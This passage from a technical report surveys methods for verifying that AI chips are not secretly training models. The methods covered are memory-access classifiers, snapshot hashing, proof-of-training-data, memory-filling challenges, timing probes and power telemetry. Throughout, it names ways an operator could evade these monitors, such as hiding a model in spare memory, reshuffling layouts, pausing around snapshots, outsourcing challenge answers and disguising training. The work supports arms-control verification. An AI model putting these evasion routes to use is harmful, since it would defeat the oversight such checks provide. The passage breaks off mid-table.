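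Compressed formats change the sizes too. Inference servers often store weights in 4 bits instead of 16, along with some scaling factors, which reduces an 8-billion-weight model from 16 GB to a little over 4 GB. Another method stores only the non-zero numbers. *MgX* describes a common version, compressed sparse row format, which uses three arrays: the non-zero values, their column positions, and pointers to where each row begins. The size of these arrays depends on the number of zeros. When Hua and colleagues applied such formats to the intermediate results of an image-recognition network, the number of memory accesses per image ranged from 1.94 million to 2.24 million, depending on the picture. Weights in this format would have a fixed size during inference, but during training they could change size and position whenever an update set a weight to zero or made a zero weight non-zero.

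### Recovering the layout from behaviour

In 2025, a group that develops monitoring tools for AI agreements tried to use programs' memory access patterns to infer what each page of GPU memory held. NVIDIA's standard counters gave totals without addresses, so the group used NVBit, a tool that inserts extra instructions into GPU programs as they load. These instructions recorded the address of each memory access and details such as whether it was a read or a write.

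Storing every access was impossible, since hundreds of thousands of threads may be using memory at once. Even a summary of 60 figures for each 4 KB page would have taken about 10 GB on an 80 GB chip. The group instead used a count-min sketch, a small table with several rows of counters. Each row uses a different formula to assign pages to counters, and each access to a page adds one to that page's counter in every row. Because several pages share each counter, the totals can be too high but never too low, so the smallest of a page's counters gives the best estimate.

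The group then ran about 1,000 inference jobs with different models, batch sizes and settings, and trained a small neural network to label each page from its pattern of use. On jobs left out of its training data, the network labelled 95% of pages correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 33%, and guessing at random about 7%.

This is good evidence that patterns of use reveal a lot about the layout, but weaker evidence that a monitor could find weights during training, because all the jobs were inference. The network may have learned that weights are pages that a program reads often and never writes to. If so, it could mislabel weights once training began to change them, which is when a monitor would need to recognise them.

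The remaining errors, 5% of pages, would come to 4 GB on a full 80 GB chip. If the network mistook some of the KV cache for weights, that data would look like weights that constantly change. A monitor could allow for this by requiring most of a large region to change together. The group had not yet tested against a host that deliberately disrupts the measurements, and it listed lower overhead as future work.

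An operator could make the search unnecessary by declaring where the weights are. The hardware would then only have to check that the chip reads the declared region as expected and doesn't write to it. But the operator could leave a genuine model in that region and train another one elsewhere on the same chip. An 80 GB chip holding an 8-billion-weight model has 64 GB left, enough for the weights, gradients and optimizer state of a model with nearly 4 billion weights. The monitor would still have to look for signs of training in the rest of the memory.

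### Layouts that keep moving

Some operators will have a legitimate reason to make their weights hard to find. Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to protect models on rented hardware from thieves who can copy the raw contents of HBM. When the weights were laid out in the usual way, the researchers could reassemble up to 11 GB of a Llama model from such a copy in about eight hours. They assumed the thief already knew the model's architecture and had one correct input-output pair to test the result against.

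CloakLM loads the layers in random order, so neighbouring virtual addresses no longer belong to neighbouring layers. It also scatters the weights over random 2 MB pages of physical memory and periodically reshuffles these pages. In tests on NVIDIA L40S GPUs, the share of contiguous pages fell from over 90% to below 3%, and the researchers could no longer reassemble even 64 MB of a model within the same eight hours. Reshuffling once every 1,000 passes had a negligible effect on response times. CloakLM takes about 300 lines of code and needs no special hardware, so an operator could adopt it easily.

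This would cause two problems for a monitor at the memory controller. The monitor could no longer recognise weights as a long stretch of neighbouring physical addresses. The chip also has to rewrite the weights to move them to different pages, so each reshuffle of an 8-billion-weight model would involve up to 16 GB of writes without changing any weights. If a pass took 20 milliseconds, as in the earlier example of 200 conversations, the reshuffle would happen every 20 seconds, about as often as the weight updates in a very large training run.

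A monitor that followed virtual addresses would avoid most of this problem, because those addresses stay the same when the physical pages are reshuffled. But it would need the table that maps virtual addresses to physical ones, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can read this table can defeat CloakLM. Exporting the table to an inspector would therefore create a new way to steal the model. The monitor could reduce that risk by keeping the table on the chip and reporting only whether the declared pages had received new values.

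## Comparing snapshots of memory over time

Instead of following every write, a monitor can record the contents of memory at two different times and compare them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the best-known scheme built on such snapshots, which uses them to check an operator's account of a training run. Detecting training from the differences between snapshots goes beyond this, and nobody appears to have tried it on a working AI chip.

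### How Shavit's scheme works

Shavit proposed a way for governments to confirm that nobody had used large numbers of AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. The chips would take snapshots of their memory, the operator would keep a record of each run, and governments would track chips from the factory to their owners so that nobody could train on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

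At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip and copies the weights from HBM to the host computer, where the operator stores them. The firmware also computes a hash of the weights, a short string of bits that serves as a fingerprint. Identical data always produces the same hash, and nobody can feasibly construct different data that matches it. The firmware keeps the hash in memory that only it can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. If inspectors later ask for the stored copy and the operator hands over an altered one, its hash won't match the original. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

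The operator also keeps a training transcript for every run. It contains the settings and random seed, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights and optimizer state from various points in the run.

Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. The operator then has to produce a transcript that accounts for each hash. To test a transcript, the verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training steps that led to the next, and checks whether the result is close to that next checkpoint. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier repeats only a few segments of it. If the transcript is genuine, the verifier can use it to learn how much computation the run took and what data it used.

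In a large training run, each chip holds only part of the model, but Shavit expects even that part to identify the run. That part's millions of values depend on all the data and settings, and it would probably be very hard to devise a different, innocent-looking run that ended in the same values. Shavit calls this plausible and leaves the proof to later work.

The scheme does not compare one snapshot with the next. Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing unrelated work such as climate modelling, and would exempt some chips from snapshots until someone found a way. Operators would also need a transcript for every run that inspectors sampled, however small, because inspectors can't tell from part of a model's weights how long the training lasted. If inspectors could detect training from the snapshots themselves, fewer chips would need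 an exemption, and a rule that covered only training could require transcripts only where weights had changed.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a forbidden run leaves n incriminating snapshots and inspectors check each one with probability p. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For n = 1,000 and p = 0.5%, this comes to about 99.3%. For n = 100 it is only 39%.

The formula assumes that inspectors choose each snapshot independently, as they could if all the hashes went to a central server. If they instead visit chips and read every hash stored on each one, the number of chips matters more than the number of snapshots. A run on 100 chips for 100 days, with one snapshot per chip every ten days, also leaves about 1,000 snapshots. But if inspectors have a 0.5% chance of visiting each chip, they will catch this run only 39% of the time.

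Shavit's own calculation counts chips. The chance that a single inspection exposes the run is

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × M))

Here H is the run's size in operations, a is the number of operations a chip performs per day, T is the run's length in days, and C is the number of chips the operator owns. The first factor is the share of the operator's chips that took part. The second factor is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot in a monitoring period of M days, if it saves f per day on average. To catch the run with probability P, inspectors need log(1 − P) / log(1 − q) inspections over the whole run.

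Shavit assumed one snapshot every ten days, monitoring periods of 30 days, a target probability of 90%, and H100 chips running at their full speed of about 10^15 operations a second. The results for year-long runs are as follows.

| Size of run (operations) | Chips in the run | Inspections a year if the operator owns 1,000 chips | If it owns 100,000 | If it owns 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
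| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

The scheme works much better for thresholds near the EU's 10^25 operations than for lower ones. To catch a run of 10^24 operations, the size at which the MIRI draft treaty's ban begins, inspectors would have to examine about 7,600 of an operator's 100,000 chips each year.

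Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need to detect training runs of about 10^25 operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The system would require about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each handled 1,000 chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

These figures are conservative because they assume the chips run at full speed. At half speed, the run would need twice as many chips, and inspectors would need about half as many inspections. Using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, and using more chips for a shorter time raises it. But the guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the legal limit. Snapshots from before a run passes the limit aren't evidence of a violation, so the run has to continue long enough afterward to produce snapshots that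 are.

### What changes between two snapshots

To detect training from memory snapshots, a monitor could divide 80 GB of HBM into 2 MB blocks and store a hash of each block. The roughly 38,000 hashes would take up 1.2 MB at 32 bytes each. Comparing them with the hashes from a second snapshot would show which blocks had changed. A single hash of the whole memory would be useless because one new entry in the KV cache would change it.

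Inference would leave the hashes of the weight blocks unchanged. Training would change nearly all the blocks that hold weights or optimizer state, about 6,700 per chip in the earlier example of eight H100s. Rounding leaves many 16-bit weights at their old values after an update, but a 2 MB block holds about a million such weights, and a change to any one of them gives the block a new hash.

*Application-Level Differential Checkpointing for HPC Applications with Dynamic Datasets* (2019) used both hashes and the kind of page marks described earlier to decide which data a scientific program needed to save again. The page marks flagged data even when the program had written back the same values, whereas the hashes flagged only real changes. Hashes would also help a monitor tell changed weights from weights moved by CloakLM, which moves 2 MB pages of weights without altering them. If the monitor's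 blocks matched those pages, a reshuffle would put the same hashes in a different order.

Like a page mark, a hash doesn't show how much of a block has changed, so a small, frequently updated buffer could make a block of static weights look active. Smaller blocks would help, but 4 KB blocks would need nearly 20 million hashes, or 625 MB per snapshot.

A monitor that stores copies of the weights could subtract one copy from another to measure the change. This could distinguish training, which changes weights gradually, from loading a different model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) measured such changes between checkpoints of a small GPT-2 model. When they joined the first part of one training run to the later part of another, the size of the change jumped at the join. However, anyone who holds a stored copy has all or part of the model.

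A compromise is to store a much smaller set of numbers calculated from the weights. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) condenses each weight matrix into a "sketch" by multiplying it by a fixed set of random directions, and uses these sketches to tie a declared run to its record. A monitor might also use them to estimate how much the weights changed, since random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances. However, a sketch would still reveal more about the weights than a hash would.

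### The time a snapshot takes

Copying 80 GB to the host over a link that carries 64 GB a second takes about 1.25 seconds. This delay is negligible for a single chip that pauses once every ten days, but in a large training run the chips wait for one another at every step, so each pause can hold up all of them. If the chips pause at different times, a run on 1,000 chips has about 100 pauses a day and loses about two minutes, while a run on 100,000 chips has about 10,000 pauses a day and loses more than three hours.

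Copying only the weights would shorten the pauses. In the eight-chip example, each chip's 2 GB share of the 16-bit weights would cross the link in about 0.03 seconds. The firmware would need the weights' location, perhaps from a declaration by the operator, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes. Hashing on the chip would avoid copying data over the link. An H100 can read its whole memory in about 24 milliseconds, although computing the hash might take longer.

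Hashing has taken much longer in practice than these estimates. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s and hashed the weights, gradients, optimizer state and training data at every step, which took about 6 seconds per step. At the usual 16 bytes per weight, each chip's share of the model and its supporting data was only about 3 GB, which would cross a 64 GB/s link in a twentieth of a second. Hashing's share of the running time rose from 4.9% on one eight-chip server to 21.4% on six servers, because the rest of the step became shorter as they added chips. They hashed on the host computer and expect on-chip hashing to remove nearly all of the added time, but they haven't yet shown this.

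### Memory that changes during the copy

If the chip keeps working while the monitor copies its memory, the snapshot can contain old values in some blocks and new ones in others. With a training step every two seconds and a copy that takes 1.25 seconds, about six in ten snapshots would be mixed in this way. Such a snapshot matches no point in the training run, so an honest operator could appear to be cheating.

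Shavit avoids most of this by freezing the chip. *CRIUgpu* (2025), a tool that saves and restores running GPU programs, also suspends them before it copies anything. *PARALLELGPUOS* (2024) describes a way to copy during normal operation. On an ordinary processor, the operating system can use its page tables to correct inconsistencies, but GPU programs bypass the operating system for speed. PARALLELGPUOS therefore predicts which areas of memory each GPU program will use and plans its copying around that use.

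Freezing the chip to take a snapshot can still stop it in the middle of a weight update. If updates take ten milliseconds of a two-second step, this affects about one snapshot in 200. This would happen far more often with gradient release, which spreads the update over the whole backward pass. The verifier would have to reconstruct the half-finished update or discard the snapshot.

A snapshot that mixes blocks read before and after a weight update is much less of a problem if the monitor only checks whether blocks have changed. Both kinds of block will differ from their state several updates earlier, so the monitor could hash memory in the background without freezing the chip.

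### Choosing the interval

Two snapshots can reveal training only if at least one update falls between them. In the earlier examples, updates came between 2 and 100 seconds apart, so a gap of five minutes would contain several. Shavit's average gap of ten days is too long for this purpose, because an inference server may load several new models in that time, and its weights would then differ between snapshots as they would after training.

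Three snapshots five minutes apart would give a clearer result. Training would change the weights in both gaps, while loading a new model would normally change them in only one. But if the monitor froze the chip for each snapshot, the operator could notice the first pause, stop training for ten minutes, then resume. With one such series every ten days, the operator would lose less than 0.1% of the run's training time.

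Taking snapshots at independent random times would solve this problem, because the time of one snapshot would not help predict the next. But if snapshots averaged one every five minutes and each required a pause, the separate pauses on thousands of chips would make a large run impossible. Hashing memory in the background would avoid the pauses. Reading 80 GB every five minutes uses about 0.27 GB a second, less than a ten-thousandth of the H100's memory bandwidth, though the hashing itself would take additional computation.

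### Keeping the weights secret

Block hashes don't reveal the values of the weights, but they do reveal some information. A verifier who has a copy of a public model could recognise its hashes if the memory layout were the same. The pattern of changes would also hint at the size of the model and the time between updates. A chip could reveal less by comparing the lists of hashes itself and reporting only how many blocks had changed.

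Checking a transcript privately is harder because someone has to process the actual weights and training data. Shavit proposes a cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The operator loads the data, and the cluster confirms that it matches the hashes, repeats some training steps and reports only whether the transcript passed. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

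Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the trusted cluster. They let an operator prove cryptographically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it. But *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a less demanding check based on gradients, describes them as still requiring too much computation for routine training of large models. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, less than a hundredth the size of GPT-2's largest version.

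### Checking the operator's record

In 2023 Shavit left open how to tell a genuine transcript from a false one. Choi and colleagues took up this problem with proof-of-training-data, a procedure that lets an operator convince a verifier that particular data produced a given set of weights. Their first safeguard is to calculate the random seed from hashes of the training data. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing even one example completely changes both. This makes it very hard to work backwards from finished weights to a false dataset.

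They also found that language models briefly do better on passages they have just trained on. For a passage d and weights W, they define

memorization(d, W) = average loss on held-out passages − loss on d

In a genuine transcript, this value tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on the passage. Testing 1% of the data was enough to expose invented checkpoints between two real ones. With this sample, the new tests used about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any repeated steps.

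The memorization test can't detect passages that the operator used but left out of the transcript, because the verifier doesn't know which passages to test. The verifier would expose them by repeating the stretch of training that used them, but could miss a modest addition to a few stretches. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data is generated during training and so can't determine the seed in advance. This is a serious gap because the MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training. Because the checkpoints come from the operator instead of the chip, proof-of-training-data alone can't reveal a run that the operator never declared.

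Researchers have more recently tried to make repeated steps match exactly. Normally they differ slightly, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions affects the rounding. Choi and colleagues therefore accept results within a tolerance. But nearly equal weights have unrelated hashes, so the verifier needs the stored copy of a snapshot for the comparison. If the steps matched exactly, the verifier could hash the repeated result and compare it with the hash from the chip, provided the memory layout was the same.

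Donaghy and colleagues achieved this by fixing the order of every sum, and anyone can now repeat any step of their run on common hardware from several makers. Their training was about five to seven times slower than with ordinary software, not counting the time spent on hashing. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports that fine-tuning steps took only about 9 to 13% longer for models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and that all 2,100 repeated steps matched exactly. *OVIG*, however, describes exact repetition as difficult to deploy in heavily optimized training systems.

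Liu and Sharma record a sketch of the weights at every update and repeat a random 1% of updates. By the sampling formula above, a run with 500 false updates would have a 99.3% chance of failing at least one check. In their tests, the method reliably caught added data, which Choi and colleagues' memorization test missed. Liu and Sharma's method increased training time by at most 19% for a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs. Their practical version assumes that the operator can't forge the output of a disguised program running on the operator's own machine, which is a weak basis for checking another state's training.

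### Snapshots by a separate processor

In flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a secure processor beside the chip takes the snapshots instead of the chip's firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, adopt Shavit's random snapshots and would store their hashes in this hardware. At an audit, the developer would supply copies of the snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and input data that explain how memory changed from one snapshot to the next. This would cover any kind of work, including inference, so it comes closer than Shavit's original scheme to using the differences between snapshots.

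Petrie and Aarne warn that such audits could take skilled engineers a lot of time, especially if developers use very different model designs. To limit how much developers reveal, they suggest keeping the logs on site unless an incident occurs, or releasing them only after a delay.

The secure processor could sit in a spare expansion slot or replace the network card, and read HBM without going through the accelerator's software. NVIDIA's chips already let other devices do this, although their confidential-computing mode currently blocks it. The data passes through several components before reaching the secure processor, and Petrie and Aarne caution that a sophisticated operator might be able to fake it.

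## Challenging a chip to show what its memory holds

A verifier can also check that a chip has no room for a second model. Suppose an operator declares that an H100 is serving a model with 8 billion weights, which takes up 16 GB, and that its KV cache needs another 44 GB. That leaves 20 GB of HBM unused. The verifier has the chip fill this space with data that the verifier can predict, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the chip had put something else there, it couldn't return the right pieces in time.

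This method doesn't require the verifier to find the weights, interpret writes or wait for an update. But it covers only memory whose contents the verifier can predict, which includes the fill and the declared weights but not the constantly changing KV cache. At 16 bytes per weight, the 44 GB set aside for the cache could instead hold the weights, gradients and optimizer state of a model with 2.75 billion weights. To close this gap, the verifier can re-run a sample of the declared work and calculate how much cache it needed, or periodically stop the work and have the chip overwrite all its memory.

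### Data that is slow to regenerate

Memory challenges come from research on small internet-connected devices, whose owners want to remove malware without handling each device. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces the idea to a 2010 protocol by Perito and Tsudik. In that protocol, a verifier sent a device as much random data as its memory could hold, and the device had to return a value calculated from all of it. Storing the data left no space for malware.

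Sending that much data to an AI server would be slow. *Memory Wipes* (2026), a report by the engineering company Amodo Design on its tests with H200 chips, puts the amount for a full rack at 500 terabytes, which would take two to three hours to send over a 400-gigabit link. Amodo's method therefore has the server generate the data itself from a short random seed, using a technique from *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024).

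The operator could try to cheat by storing only the seed and regenerating each piece on request. To prevent this, the technique makes every piece depend on others. Each location n receives a label, 32 bytes long in Amodo's tests:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

Here H is a hash function and p₁ to pₖ are other locations, called the parents of n. To regenerate one label, the chip must first regenerate its parents, then their parents, and so on. Some labels would still be quick to rebuild, so the chip discards those and keeps only labels that take at least γ hashes. If q is the number of hashes a cheater could compute before the verifier's deadline, the check is secure when

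q < γ

Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond. The ordinary server processor in its tests computed 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in a millisecond, so Amodo set γ for the server's main memory higher, at 65,536. Reading a stored label takes only about 100 nanoseconds, which leaves an honest operator plenty of time. Amodo also used different hash functions for HBM and main memory. The GPU is slow at the function used for main memory, so an operator can't cheat by using it to help the processor compute hashes.

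Discarding the easy labels makes the fill slow. With one large network of labels for 130 GiB of memory, the server would have to compute about 2,084 labels for each one it kept, and the fill would take 61 hours. Amodo reduced the time by splitting the memory into small sections, each with its own network, and filling many at once. With the γ of 32,768 Amodo chose for the GPU, a section of HBM holds 1 MiB. Amodo's first published times were wrong because they left out part of the requirement to discard easy labels, and the company has since corrected them.

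### How many pieces to request

In one published example, an operator hides a 1 GB model among 100 chips with 192 GB of memory each. The model takes up about 0.005% of their combined memory, so the verifier has to account for more than 99.99% of that memory to rule out its presence.

Random requests can reach this precision with fairly little time, data and computation. By the sampling formula used earlier for snapshots, about 58,000 requests would have a 95% chance of hitting at least one missing label. At one millisecond each, they would take about a minute, and the answers would total less than 2 MB. The verifier also has to compute the right answers, but only for the sections it samples. With 1 MiB sections, this takes about 0.3% of the work the chips do to fill their memory.

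The published proofs cover much smaller memories than an accelerator's. Gil-Pons and colleagues give an example in which 71 timed requests prove that a device has erased 90% of an 8-kilobyte memory, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cheater passes. An older protocol could prove that only 1/32 of the memory had been erased. The team tested seven protocols on three microcontrollers, the largest with 440 kilobytes, and found that slow devices took several seconds.

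A verifier that only needs to detect training could accept a gap larger than 0.005%. A 1 GB model has 500 million weights at two bytes each, but training it at the usual 16 bytes per weight takes 8 GB, or about 0.04% of the memory in the example.

### Ruling out help from other machines

A chip could pass a challenge by fetching the answer from another computer. Older protocols assumed that the device was completely cut off during the test. Bursuc and colleagues replaced this with a weaker assumption, that any outside helper is too far away to respond before the deadline. Their protocols use many short rounds, each requesting one small block and timing the answer, because a single long calculation would give a cheater time to get help or rebuild missing data. Bursuc and colleagues proved that a device that passes enough rounds must have erased all but a small part of its memory.

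In a data centre, the helper may be in the same rack. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, MIRI working paper, 2026) estimates that fetching data directly from another server's memory takes one to two microseconds, so Amodo's one-millisecond deadline would allow hundreds of fetches. The verifier therefore has to set a far shorter deadline, disconnect the machines from one another, or fill the memory of all of them at the same time.

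Cankaya's design includes "memory pinging", in which a probe on a server's network connection sends challenges and times the answers. The probe can request pieces of the declared model, to check that the server holds it, or pieces of filler data, to check that no memory is free. On a carefully tuned connection, timing noise would be in the tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds. Fetching the data from elsewhere would add one to two microseconds, which should be noticeable because it is about ten times the noise. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

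The cost of pinging depends on whether the verifier wants to challenge each server separately. Cankaya's main source of evidence is a set of network taps, which record hashes of the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers. A small change to the taps might be enough to challenge the group as a whole, but one probe per server would be expensive. Cankaya therefore treats pinging as an optional addition.

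### Wiping everything and reloading an approved model

In a full memory wipe, the operator stops the declared work and starts a stripped-down operating system that fills HBM, the host's memory and the disks. The verifier challenges random locations in all three. The operator then reloads a model from an approved list, and the verifier checks the model's hash.

A wipe destroys any changed weights and optimizer state on the machine, along with the KV cache. It doesn't show whether the chip was training beforehand, but training would have to start again from the approved model unless the operator had saved the results elsewhere. Proposals usually combine wipes with limits on communication between chips to make that harder. The machines also have to be full at the same moment, or an operator could move data between disks or servers ahead of the wipe.

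Amodo Design estimates from its H200 tests that wiping one compute tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes excluding its disks, but could take more than 24 hours if its roughly 15 terabytes of disk space were included. The company's 1-terabyte test drive was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 GiB and averaged only 160 MiB a second, so filling it took about an hour and 35 minutes. Writing to several drives in parallel might help, and Amodo is also considering data centres that keep their disks outside the trays.

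One 43-minute wipe a day would take up about 3% of a chip's working time, not counting the time to reload the model. Some proposals call for wipes every few minutes, so that the operator can't finish loading newly trained weights onto the machines over a slow link before the next wipe erases them. Current methods are much too slow for that. Cutting the power would clear HBM and the host's memory faster, but it wouldn't clear the disks, and the verifier would need some other proof that the power had been off.

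### Memory that a wipe can't reach

The wiping software can't overwrite the operating system and drivers it needs to run. Amodo first tried its method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, where it erased more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory. The machine crashed when the software overwrote areas it should have spared. For larger systems, Amodo expects a minimal operating system to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped. If that figure applies to each GB200 tray, which has four GPUs, 100 GPUs would have up to 25 GiB unwiped, about 25 times the size of the hidden model in the published example.

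The verifier could reduce the gap by checking that the remaining memory holds only a known operating system and known drivers. Gil-Pons and colleagues call this memory attestation and treat it as a separate problem from erasure. Attestation would be hard to apply to memory that firmware reserves for itself and doesn't let other software read.

A researcher who reviewed ways to confirm that chips run only inference thought wipes might be impractical for this reason and because the verifier may not know exactly what hardware the operator has. A challenge proves only that a machine stores at least a certain amount of data, so it can't reveal extra memory that the operator never declared. Small memories also add up, since the L2 caches of 100 H100s hold 5 GB in total and network switches have their own memory. In a later note, the same researcher was more hopeful and judged that such measures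 could be developed at short notice and that proof of memory in particular was probably workable. Amodo's tests support the claim that memory can be filled and challenged, but they haven't reached the required precision on a full rack.

### Probing a chip while it works

Monfared and colleagues tested four probes that run alongside a chip's normal work and don't rely on trusted parts in the chip or its host computer. In each, a remote challenger sends a puzzle containing fresh random numbers, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The challenger then checks the answer and how long it took. If other work is using the same part of the chip, the answer arrives late.

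| Probe | What the chip has to do | What slows it down | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Search for an input whose hash falls below a target, with 1 MiB of memory per attempt | Other use of the cores and memory | NVIDIA T4 |
| Delay function | Square large numbers many times, each time starting from the last result | Other use of the general-purpose cores | NVIDIA T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns | Other use of the tensor cores, which do most of a model's arithmetic | NVIDIA H100 |
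| Memory residency | Hash data from a stored 60 GB random block | Part of the block being outside HBM | NVIDIA H100 |

On the T4, an older and much smaller chip than the H100, proof-of-work puzzles took longer when a language model with 1.1 billion weights (about 2 GB of memory) was running, and longer still with one of about 7 billion (about 9 GB). The delay function also slowed down when models were running, including a version of Llama 2 that took up 12 GB. The size of the slowdown depended on how heavily each model used the general-purpose cores. On the H100, larger models delayed the matrix puzzle more.

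A single slow answer to a proof-of-work puzzle is weak evidence, because the solving time depends on luck. Each attempt has the same small chance of success, so solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. A verifier would need around 100 solutions to estimate the mean to within about 10%. The matrix puzzle has the same drawback, but the delay function always takes the same number of steps, so its times vary much less.

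The residency test is the closest of the four to the memory challenges described above. The chip stores the 60 GB block in HBM, and the challenger asks for a hash at a random moment within each two-minute period. Computing the hash requires reading the block in an unpredictable order. In 550 tests, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the host's memory than when it was in HBM. Monfared and colleagues then ran several language models while the block was in HBM. The largest, with 72 billion weights, didn't fit alongside the block, so part of the block spilled into the host's memory and the answers became slower. The researchers could still distinguish HBM from host memory when the challenge came over a network, and when the chip had read through the block shortly beforehand.

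An operator might send the puzzle to a different chip. Monfared and colleagues propose mixing the small rounding differences between GPU models into the puzzle. This could expose a different GPU model, but not a second H100 used in place of the first.

Proof of work, the delay function and the matrix puzzle ran continuously during ten-minute runs, raising power consumption, using extra memory and noticeably reducing the number of tokens the language model produced. The residency test had a negligible effect on power and speed, but its block fills three quarters of an H100's memory. An 8-billion-weight model would fit in the remaining 20 GB, but would leave only 4 GB for its KV cache, enough for about 30,000 tokens. Without the block, there would be room for about 490,000. A server with many users would therefore lose most of its capacity. A smaller block would leave more memory for the cache,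 but also more for a hidden model.

All four probes also need calibration. Monfared and colleagues didn't set thresholds for when an answer counts as late, and they didn't measure detection or false-alarm rates. The normal response time depends on the chip, the difficulty of the puzzle, the network and the declared work, so a verifier would have to measure it for each combination. Cankaya warns that a failed check isn't enough to show cheating, because a hardware fault or a software error could also cause it. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate failed checks.

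Monfared and colleagues ran the probes alongside inference but not training, so their results don't show whether the two would affect response times differently. A late answer indicates only that something else is using the chip or its memory. The residency test still limits the size of a hidden training run. In the 20 GB left on an H100, an operator could run a finished model with 10 billion weights at two bytes each, but could train one with at most 1.25 billion, because training takes 16 bytes per weight even before counting activations. For this limit to hold, the verifier would also have to account for the host's memory, where the operator could otherwise keep the optimizer state.

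## Inferring weight updates from telemetry and power draw

The methods described so far need access to memory or answers from the chip. A verifier can also look for outward signs of training, such as power draw and temperature. Computing gradients takes extra arithmetic, and each weight update briefly changes the chip's power draw. Rahman and Tajdari, and separately Gargiulo and Kulp, built classifiers that use such signs. These detected nearly all ordinary training, but less of some kinds of training that the researchers had disguised.

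### Why training draws power differently

In a typical layer, the forward pass needs one matrix multiplication to produce the layer's output. The backward pass needs two, one for the gradients of the layer's inputs and one for the gradients of its weights, according to *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of GPU power measurements. Training therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference with the same model. Rahman and Tajdari argue that it also takes about three times as much energy, so an operator can shift this energy use around or train less, but can't avoid it.

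The argument compares training and inference on the same number of tokens, but a verifier usually doesn't know how many tokens were processed. Using three times the energy also doesn't mean drawing three times the power. In the *LLM-PowerTrace* measurements, larger models and batches raised power only until the chip approached its limit, after which the extra work took more time. During inference, a server processes many tokens at once while it reads a prompt and draws a lot of power, much as training does. It draws less while it generates text, because the chip spends more time waiting for memory. High average power could therefore come from training or from a server that reads long prompts. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, conclude from measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation.

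Average arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory, is also an unreliable sign of training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range typical of training. Prompt reading by small language models had almost the same intensity as training. A classifier therefore has to use patterns over time.

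The update contributes to such a pattern because memory speed limits how fast it runs. By the formulas given earlier, Adam performs about 12 arithmetic operations and moves 28 bytes per weight. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so its arithmetic units are almost idle during the update and its power draw should fall.

With Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, the weight update may not cause a drop in power draw, because Muon multiplies matrices as part of the update. In *Spectral Allocation* (2026), these multiplications took 8.8% of each training step for a model with 1 billion weights on a workstation GPU.

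### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used nine NVML readings that any recent NVIDIA GPU provides: how busy the cores are, how busy the memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the chip and its host computer. Collecting these readings once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip, and they don't directly reveal the operator's code, weights or data.

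They also don't show what the chip writes. NVIDIA's documentation for *nvmlUtilization_t* defines the memory-activity reading as the percentage of time in which memory "was being read or written".

The power reading is too slow to capture a short update. On the H100, it is normally an average over the past second, according to *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023). If power fell by half during a ten-millisecond update, that average would fall by only 0.5%, so the classifier has to recognise training from slower changes.

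To train and test it, Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200 data-centre chip, with up to eight chips in a server. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours.

| Type of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 446 | Image recognition, language models with up to 70 billion weights |
| Disguised training | 421 | Twenty families of disguise |
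| Inference | 352 | Text, image and speech models |
| Other | 185 | Scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, idle chips |

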